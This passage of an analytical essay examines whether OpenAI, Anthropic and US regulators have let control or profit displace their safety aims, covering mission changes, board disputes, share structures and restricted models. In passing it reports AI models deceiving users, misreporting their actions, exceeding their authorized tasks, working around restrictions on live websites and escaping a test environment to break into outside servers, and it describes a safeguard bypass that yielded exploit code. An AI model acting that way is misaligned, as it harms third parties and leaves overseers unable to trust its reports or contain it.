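*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated OpenAI's commitments in April without mentioning the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That is a weaker commitment, because a lab can collaborate on a safety problem for six months and then resume competing, keeping all its models and customers. Euronews (2026) noted that the 2018 version mentions building AGI safely and beneficially, while the new one says society must also contend with each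 new level of capability.

There may be a good reason for the change. In 2018 it was easier to imagine a single project pulling ahead. A lab with several close rivals might not know which one to help, and helping one could make the others race harder. But Altman promised in *Our principles* to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, and he gave no reason for leaving this one out. He didn't withdraw it, though, so the omission is a warning sign and won't be a case of displacement unless OpenAI refuses to help a rival that plainly qualifies.

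### Capital and the wording of the mission

After the break with Musk, the founders still needed money. In January 2018 Brockman reported that the people they had approached were willing to donate, but much more willing to invest. He wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not seriously compete with Google on its existing funding. Karpathy thought becoming a for-profit would bring in investment, but that investors might push OpenAI in the wrong directions.

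By March 2018, Altman was considering a deal in which four or five large companies would invest and could receive at most 50 times what they put in. OpenAI announced a capped-profit company inside the nonprofit in March 2019.

The need for capital explains this decision best. Founders who cared only about profit would have had little reason to add a cap, which suggests that they still saw money as a means. Whether that means already conflicted with the purpose depends on how dangerous AI would have become if OpenAI had stayed small, which nobody can judge with much confidence.

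OpenAI's nonprofit describes its mission every year in a tax return, and the American tax authority can judge the organization against that description. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the filings for 2016 to 2024. The main changes were:

| Year | Wording of the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Benefit humanity without needing a financial return, help the world build safe AI, and share plans openly |
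| 2018 | Drops the sharing of plans |
| 2021 | Replaces helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying it |
| 2022 | Adds the word "safely" |
| 2024 | Keeps only the aim that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The 2021 change fits the view that control became an end. A competitor that builds safe AI fulfils OpenAI's purpose if that purpose is to help the world build it, but its success is a failure for OpenAI if the purpose is to build the AI itself. The 2024 change suggests a financial motive instead, because it removed the statement that OpenAI was free of any need for a financial return, along with every mention of safety.

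But the 2024 version also removed building AI from the mission and left only the outcome, which we wouldn't expect on the control view. It closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI may just have updated its tax return to match a sentence it had used for years.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later. Stokel-Walker describes an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors, after which most of the directors who had removed Altman left the board. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal.

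The distinction between trust and safety may be less sharp than the review suggests. Directors who can't rely on what a chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if they first caught him misleading them about something else. But the details are still contested, and until they are established, nobody can say whether keeping Altman would have conflicted with OpenAI's purpose.

The board's decision to reinstate Altman is easier to interpret. The board could legally dismiss anyone, but it needed staff to run the models and investors to pay for the computers, and both groups could take their work and money elsewhere. Some employees were probably thinking of their shares, and others may have trusted Altman or feared that breaking up OpenAI would leave the field to less careful companies. Money and loyalty to Altman therefore explain his return better than the board's attachment to control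 does, since directors who cared most about their own power would have been slower to give it up.

### The new company and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and replaced its capped returns with ordinary shares. Investors generally prefer uncapped returns, so the need for capital again explains the change well.

It explains less well why the nonprofit kept the right to appoint and replace every director. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little say over the business. A memorandum with California's attorney general sets out the powers it did keep, including its safety committee's authority to halt a release. Public officials were therefore responsible for much of the nonprofit's control, so that control is not good evidence of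 what OpenAI's leaders wanted.

Aprill also pointed out that many directors sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the nonprofit's board, has more distance from the company, as does Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The arrangement will face a real test if the committee wants to stop a profitable model that meets all of OpenAI's thresholds.

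Musk had sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI betrayed its original mission by becoming a for-profit business. OpenAI's other founders said he had known of their plans all along. Each side had some support in the documents. Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company in 2017, provided he controlled it. In a filing, his lawyers quoted Brockman's private diary from November 2017 to argue that the other founders secretly had different plans only weeks after recommitting to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* responds to that filing.

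*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported on May 18 that, after three weeks of testimony, the jury had found Musk's suit too late under a three-year limit and had not ruled on its merits. The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Because the case was decided only on timing, its outcome is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's founders were doing than the emails are.

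### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor at staying within authorized tasks and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

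OpenAI had expected the model to power ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, so shelving it was expensive. The decision is evidence against the view that the company always puts revenue first. A month earlier, OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run to strengthen its safeguards.

Still, customers don't want a coding assistant that deletes the wrong files and hides it, so a company that cared only about profit might also have held the model back, particularly if it expected to have a better one soon. OpenAI did release another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a model that served customers perfectly but made it slightly easier for strangers to build a weapon would be far stronger evidence of concern for safety, because it would cost OpenAI revenue and protect people who pay it nothing.

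The decision also doesn't show whether OpenAI was motivated by safety or by attachment to control, since both are reasons to hold back a model that ignores its limits. A better test is a case in which a feared danger turned out to be small, and OpenAI has at least one. In 2019 it hesitated to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it wasn't sure how the model would affect society, then released it later that year. Altman now calls the worry misplaced. OpenAI afterward kept the inner workings of several stronger models private and sold access to them, which was good business but could also be justified on safety grounds. Still, the company loosened its control over GPT-2 when it learned more, which counts against the claim that it never loosens control.

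### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Three days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute relates to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

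OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

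The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep advanced AI monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI has talked about the dismissals has made their former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

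A lab needs rules about sensitive information, partly to keep dangerous methods away from thieves. Such rules would defeat their purpose if staff became too afraid to tell an investigator what had gone wrong. OpenAI could ask staff whether this is happening, so if it is and the company changes nothing, all three conditions for displacement will be nearly met. The second condition is still in doubt. METR published a detailed report in late August, before the dismissals became public, so that investigation was not prevented, but the next one would be more informative.

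Nobody outside OpenAI can judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers sent, to whom, and under which instructions. It would also help to know how the company treats similar conduct unrelated to safety. If an engineer sent equally sensitive material to a chip supplier, a mere warning would suggest that OpenAI is guarding itself against scrutiny, while dismissal would suggest that its rules are simply strict. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee among others, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), and that committee could ask to read the messages and publish its conclusions. The known facts are consistent with a wish to control information or protect the business, and also with a real breach of security.

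### Whether every lab follows the market

In *Coming Soon*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry. She concludes that money has become the end and that corporate structure alone does not hold AI companies to their missions under financial pressure. She expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, although listings also bring stricter disclosure rules and allow shareholders to campaign.

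Her finding seriously weakens the explanation that OpenAI's record is due to the temperament of Altman or Musk. If an ordinary corporation, a former nonprofit and a company with an independent trust all behave alike, the cause is more likely something they share, such as their need for capital.

Safety organizations need money because they all decided to be at the frontier. When Sutskever asked for more funding in July 2017, he said it would give OpenAI a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He wanted the money to gain influence, and he wanted influence for the sake of safety. An organization can therefore follow the market and still want influence for its own sake.

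To refute the control reading, Lévesque would need cases in which companies repeatedly chose money over control. OpenAI's founders gave up Musk's money in 2017 because he wanted control in return. In 2023, OpenAI's board gave up control when investors and staff objected. Her finding therefore adds a strong pressure towards profit to the explanation, but it does not show that control never became an end as well.

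A selection effect may also exaggerate how much companies change. An AI lab that turned investors away would soon have fallen too far behind to appear in a comparison of leading companies, much like the homeless shelters that spent everything on flats and closed. The remaining labs would all follow the market, even if few had ever changed their aims.

Fried (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, worries about the opposite problem. He argues that "mission" directors control both companies, that investors cannot hold them to account, and that they may sacrifice profits for humanity's benefit. He compares them to the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's, whom its owner, Unilever, could not remove, and calls that experiment a spectacular failure. Fried describes what directors are allowed to do and Lévesque what companies have done, so both could be right if directors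 have the power to put the mission ahead of profits but seldom use it.

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, is an example of a lab without such directors. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for an independent legal structure, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks that year. Musk had complained to his colleagues in 2016 about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but its leaders seem to have shared some of his worry.

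A shortage of money does not explain Google's refusal. Karpathy estimated that DeepMind cost about $250 million to run in 2016, excluding computing power; Google's parent company earned about $20 billion that year. Google may have wanted to keep control of a valuable business, or it may have thought it could manage the technology more safely than an independent lab could. In either case, DeepMind's leaders had no legal means of overruling Google, whereas OpenAI's board could dismiss its chief executive, although the one it dismissed returned after four days.

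## Anthropic's record, 2021 to 2026

Demis Hassabis stayed at Google after it refused DeepMind independence, but Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. According to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), which draws on former employees, the founders thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of those employees also said that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had personal conflicts with Sam Altman. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community.

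### The race to the top

Anthropic builds the technology it fears because its founders accepted the argument that somebody will build it anyway, so careful people should be among the builders. They also argued that one careful company can change the others, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". If Anthropic adopts a safeguard and its models still sell, rivals can no longer argue that the safeguard would ruin them. Customers, recruits and legislators may then come to expect it from everyone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's reply to a critic, in which he wrote that this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

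Being at the frontier is therefore a means, and it adds danger, because another leading lab is another possible source of disaster. Suppose four careless labs each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and a careful fifth lab would add 1. If it joins, the total rises from 8 to 9. Joining makes the world safer only if the new lab gets each of the others below 1.75, a cut of one eighth, and the cut has to be larger if its arrival also makes them hurry. If the careful lab instead replaces a careless one, the total immediately falls to 7. Nobody knows the real figures, but the success of Anthropic's strategy depends on how its rivals have responded to it.

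The strategy is working if rivals adopt a costly safeguard soon after Anthropic does and keep it when it hurts their sales. Published safety frameworks are probably the best example so far. Anthropic released its own in September 2023, and OpenAI and others have them too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws also bind companies that never cared what Anthropic did.

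The strategy is failing if rivals copy Anthropic's products but not its safeguards, or if Anthropic lowers its own standard to keep up with them. Anthropic might not notice the second failure. In 2026 the company commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and anyone who believes this could mistake lowering a standard to keep up for a gain in safety. Amodei later accepted that the comment could have been handled better. It would help to know which safeguard Anthropic would keep even if that meant falling to second place.

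### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. For example, if a model was about to become useful to someone making a biological weapon and Anthropic's security was still too weak to keep thieves from copying it, the company would have had to pause until it fixed its security, even if no accident had occurred.

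This promise survived several revisions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, has a different design. It now begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a long section on Risk Reports, including how to choose outside reviewers and what access to give them. An appendix contains commitments related to competitors. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms prompted Amodei's reply, complained that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk.

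When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it wrote that more than two years with the policy had taught it a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

The new reports give outsiders something to dispute publicly, which a promise to pause doesn't do by itself, but they don't oblige anyone to stop. Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting while affirming that the risk was low.

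Anthropic issued three more versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) by the end of May, and version 3.4 on July 8. That makes five versions in 134 days, compared with four in the policy's first twenty months. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing the changes, and frequent small corrections may show care. But rules do little to restrain a company that can rewrite them every few weeks.

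Anthropic protected its place at the frontier by dropping a promise that might have made it lose that place. Giving up a rule is not in itself goal displacement, but if anything was displaced here, it was replaced by the aim of staying at the frontier.

Learning explains part of the change. Anthropic may have found its capability levels hard to define or its safeguards hard to assess. Those difficulties would be a reason to write a better trigger for a pause, but they explain less well why the company stopped binding itself to one.

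Competitive pressure explains more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's listing documents to mean that it will not slow down alone, because slowing down is useless unless the whole industry does it. This argument is serious, since a lab that stops while less careful rivals continue loses its influence and may not reduce the danger. But Anthropic's founders had come from one of those rivals, and the same argument was available to them in 2023, when the company made its promise.

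So something else must have changed. Anthropic may have learned that its rivals would not follow it in making a binding promise to pause. In that case, the race to the top led them to publish frameworks but not to adopt the most expensive commitment. Or pausing may have become too expensive for Anthropic itself. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion and committed itself to roughly $800 billion of computing power, and obligations that large make it hard to stop work on its models for six months.

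I would call this competitive pressure with some learning, not yet displacement, because nobody can show that pausing alone would have made people safer. The case for displacement would be much clearer if the other leading labs offered a pause that outsiders could verify and Anthropic refused. Amodei has publicly called for AI development to slow down, so he would find a refusal hard to explain.

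### Who holds power after the stock listing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of general votes in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
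| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of general votes, including the election of three directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors |

The founders can therefore block any ordinary shareholder proposal and any attempt to replace the three directors they elect. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, which means the founders together own roughly a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and the same 50.1 percent of the votes.

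Any four of the seven founders can direct that vote, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If no four agree, the founders' share votes in the same proportions as the public's. The founders lose that share after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, an arrangement that companies have used to hold off hostile takeovers.

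The trust's main power is choosing four of the seven directors. If those four think a release is too dangerous, they can outvote the other three, and if they don't act, the trust can replace them. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to leave a decision such as a risky release to the board. The trust might learn of a dangerous release only after it has happened.

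The trust may have other powers. Four days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Bilanz republished the article in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, found that the company had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but that the agreement governing the trust was not public.

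The trust can also be overruled. In June, Fortune described a paper that found that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders can now overrule it if the employees vote with them. Needing the employees' votes is a check on the founders, but not an entirely independent one, because many employees own shares and work for the founders.

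In 2026 the trust left some of its power unused. On April 14, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. During those months only three of the six directors were trust appointees, and under the rules at the time, Amodei, the chief executive the trust was designed to restrain, could break a tie. The delay was more likely slowness than a plot, but an oversight body that leaves a seat empty for five months may not act fast enough in an emergency.

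Anthropic wants its trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The founders helped choose the first trustees, who now elect their own successors. Frazier said this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

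The founders' majority is weak evidence of their motives, because this kind of control is so common. Of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, and Lichtenberg cites research in which such companies outperformed comparable stocks. Founders with no safety mission want this control too, and investors accept it. The trust and the pledge are more unusual, and both make simple greed a poor explanation. But people who value being in charge might willingly give up most of their wealth if they could keep their votes.

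The founders' control ends when founders leave, but not when the danger passes, when a competent regulator takes over, or on a fixed date after which shareholders could decide whether to renew it. An arrangement meant purely as a safeguard could have included any of these conditions. Founders who trusted themselves more than anyone else would probably have written the arrangement as Anthropic did, and they might be right to trust themselves.

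### The split with the safety movement

On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

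Critics object to Anthropic mostly because of its success, even though it has perhaps the best safety reputation of any lab. Calvin's complaints include the company's huge purchases of computing power, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude's now leading 26 percent of its AI development tasks. Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that using AI to improve AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The protesters consider a careful company that makes this happen sooner more dangerous than a careless one that can't do it.

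Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company wants to show "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". Amodei called the purchases and research spending ordinary business and a consequence of a strategy Anthropic has held for years. He conceded that Anthropic had handled some other matters badly, including a draft bill it shared with Congress. He also wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost daily.

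Some of this disagreement is about how hard alignment will be. If it is difficult but careful engineering can solve it, Anthropic's presence at the frontier is probably good. If it is far harder than that, careful engineering at full speed doesn't help much. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction, and thinks a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires. A critic's disagreement with Anthropic about the difficulty of alignment doesn't show that the company's aims have changed.

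Losing these allies also matters because people who share an organization's purpose but don't work for it are well placed to notice when it drifts. In its early years Anthropic could hire people who shared its purpose, but many of its more than 5,000 current employees came for other reasons. Former employees told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. If the company comes to treat its former allies as another hostile lobby, it will lose some of its best-informed critics.

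### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei's main defence is a list of decisions that cost the company money. Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It delayed the release of Claude Mythos Preview, refused to sell to companies based in China, and backed American export controls on AI. It also had a dispute with the Department of War. Amodei acknowledged that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each of these. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, though he doesn't suspect a scheme.

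Anthropic's biological safeguards are the most convincing evidence that the company values more than profit. Its filters against biological weapons are strict enough to get in the way of honest biologists, who pay for Claude and may go elsewhere, and they mostly protect people who aren't customers. A company that had come to value only profit would have weaker filters, unless it feared lawsuits or new laws more than losing those biologists' business.

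Anthropic's support for SB 53 is better evidence against an attachment to control than its gift of 5 percent of its shares to charity and its mission, because the law gives a state some power over the company. The gift, worth more than $80 billion at the first day's closing price, cost shareholders a great deal, but the shares went into Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, so the company kept its influence.

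Anthropic also wrote in its prospectus that it had chosen not to develop "certain commercially attractive offerings", such as image and video generators, in order to save computing power for research and safety (Reuters report, reproduced in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026)). A company short of chips might have made the same choice for commercial reasons, because AI that writes software pays better than AI that makes videos.

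On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

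Suspending live tests made Anthropic's own work harder, because many customers use Claude online and a test on a closed network can miss the behaviour that caused the trouble. Anthropic had other reasons to act, since it was about to sell shares to the public and another incident would have been embarrassing. What it does with the suspension over time will help show whether it treats control as a means or an end. If better safeguards make live tests safe again and Anthropic restores them, it was treating the suspension as a precaution. If it never restores them, it may learn less from its evaluations, even if they look tidier.

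### Restricted and internal-only models

When a lab restricts a powerful model, it both protects the public and increases its own power, so the restriction alone can't show which the lab wanted. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best-documented example. In April 2026 the company gave the model, which was exceptionally good at hacking, only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model.

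Mythos posed a real danger. Epoch AI, a research institute, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A bank in the program could repair its systems early. A small hospital outside the program would benefit when somebody fixed software that both of them used, but not if the flaw was in software that only the hospital ran. Anthropic, which nobody had elected, decided who was in the program.

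The program has been better at finding flaws than at getting them fixed. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had been sent to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent had been fixed. Most of the flaws remained because there were too few people to repair them, and restricting access to the model gave those people more time but didn't otherwise address the shortage.

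Anthropic soon dropped the restriction. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave up much of its control while keeping some of the protection, as we would expect if it treated control as a means. But the release also brought in revenue, so it doesn't help us tell concern for safety from a wish for money.

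Keeping a model entirely inside the company is harder to judge, because outsiders may not know the model exists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. One proposal is to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

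That would keep the models away from criminals, but it would not protect anyone from the models themselves. An unreleased OpenAI model, for example, was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company also said that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. A lab looking for an excuse to hoard its best models would have had little reason to say this. But saying that it "may" hold back is a weaker commitment than Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause.

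Internal use can also concentrate power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) warned that companies might cut back on outside access for competitive gain while using their best systems to automate AI research. If a lab is three months ahead of its rivals and a private model doubles the speed of its research for a year, it will do two years' work while they do one, and finish fifteen months ahead. Its customers would see only the older models, and legislators might keep writing rules for those.

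The lab would not necessarily lose money either. Mills describes a plan in which companies would sell what a model produces, for instance in science or business, without selling access to the model. A lab could then earn a fortune from a private model while telling the public it was withholding the model for safety. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and under this plan outsiders would find it very difficult to tell whether they had.

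Stix and colleagues recommended that labs extend their safety frameworks to internal use, limit which staff can use the strongest systems, set up oversight bodies, and tell selected outsiders, including government agencies, what those systems can do. None of these measures would give criminals access to a dangerous model. Anthropic's record is mixed. Calvin objects that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its scaling policy contains nothing binding on internal deployment, but Mowshowitz reports that the company is willing to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. How much Anthropic lets these evaluators see of its internal models, and whom it lets them tell, will be better evidence of its motives than its decision not to sell those models.

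## Governments and AI regulators

Anthropic alone decided which organizations could use Mythos Preview. The American government has since claimed a role in such decisions. The European Union has written its own powers over AI into law, and Britain relies mainly on research. Each government says its control serves some outcome, so it matters whether anyone measures that outcome and would notice if the control stopped helping.

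### Early access to new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create a process for developers to show the government their strongest models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose, receive the model. Participation is voluntary, and under one clause, this section of the order cannot be read as authorizing a licensing requirement.

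The order is fairly clearly meant to reduce successful attacks, since much of it concerns protecting government networks, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It requires officials to test models but doesn't require them to count attacks or repaired flaws, and it sets no date for ending or reviewing the arrangement.

Without such counts, officials cannot tell how long early access should last. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry pushed for 14. If the government used a new model to find 400 serious flaws in software that utilities run, and programmers could fix five a day, they would fix 70 in 14 days, 150 in 30 days, and all 400 in 80 days. If they could fix 50 a day, they would finish in eight days, and a longer wait would only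 delay the model. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs, so the figures should be easy to collect.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department issued a mandatory directive barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The department relied on export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad and can also cover foreigners inside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

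The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, write code showing how to exploit it. When Anthropic repeated the test, every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the controls did not stop attackers from getting anything in the Amazon report, and the government could have found this out by trying the same prompts on other models.

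Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The model was also only three days old, and officials could reasonably fear that somebody who had got past the safeguards once would soon find a more dangerous way through. On June 26 they began loosening their control by letting a set of American organizations have Mythos back. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and government researchers tested it. Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick citing an evaluation of "diversion risks". The controls had lasted 18 days, and an agency that wanted control for its own sake could have found reasons to keep them longer.

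The new filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* questions whether the model had seriously frightened officials and suggests that they were continuing a feud with Anthropic. The quick reversal, after 18 days, fits a hasty precaution better than a feud, but 18 days was long enough if officials only wanted to warn other companies.

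### Whether the voluntary system amounts to licensing

On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner recounts this in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that several steps together, rather than any single one, created a licensing system, because the president now determines which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. He returned to the subject in Lawfare with *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner's think tank leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June.

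Strictly speaking, the export controls did not contradict the order's clause on licensing, because the clause limits only what one section of the order authorizes, and Commerce relied on export law. Conner calls them a stark contradiction of the clause, and his case is in one respect stronger than his wording suggests, because for 18 days giving a foreign user access to these models did require a licence. Lutnick acknowledged this when he announced that one was "no longer required".

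An article in Just Security argued that the courts would quickly stop any permit system that had no basis in a statute. But the courts can protect companies only if one of them sues, and a lab that has watched a rival lose its two best models overnight may prefer to agree to a request, in which case the government never has to refuse anyone a licence. OpenAI may also have agreed because it shared the officials' worries, but outsiders can't distinguish that from fear.

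Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the order builds what a regulator would need but doesn't make it mandatory. Both complaints can be right, because a voluntary framework could in practice bind only the labs that officials dislike.

The White House says it finished the framework on August 1, but it has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four government offices on September 1 to find out which companies take part and what legal authority the framework rests on. Conner noted that outsiders still did not know in mid-October which models the framework covers or whether labs may share them with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing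 to release information.

Secrecy makes it nearly impossible to test for goal displacement, because at present the public might not even learn how many models officials have delayed. Even if the public knew that officials had delayed 12 models in a year and that 10 had turned out to be harmless, it couldn't tell from those figures whether the officials had been prudent or had stopped caring whether delays helped.

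### The dispute with the Pentagon

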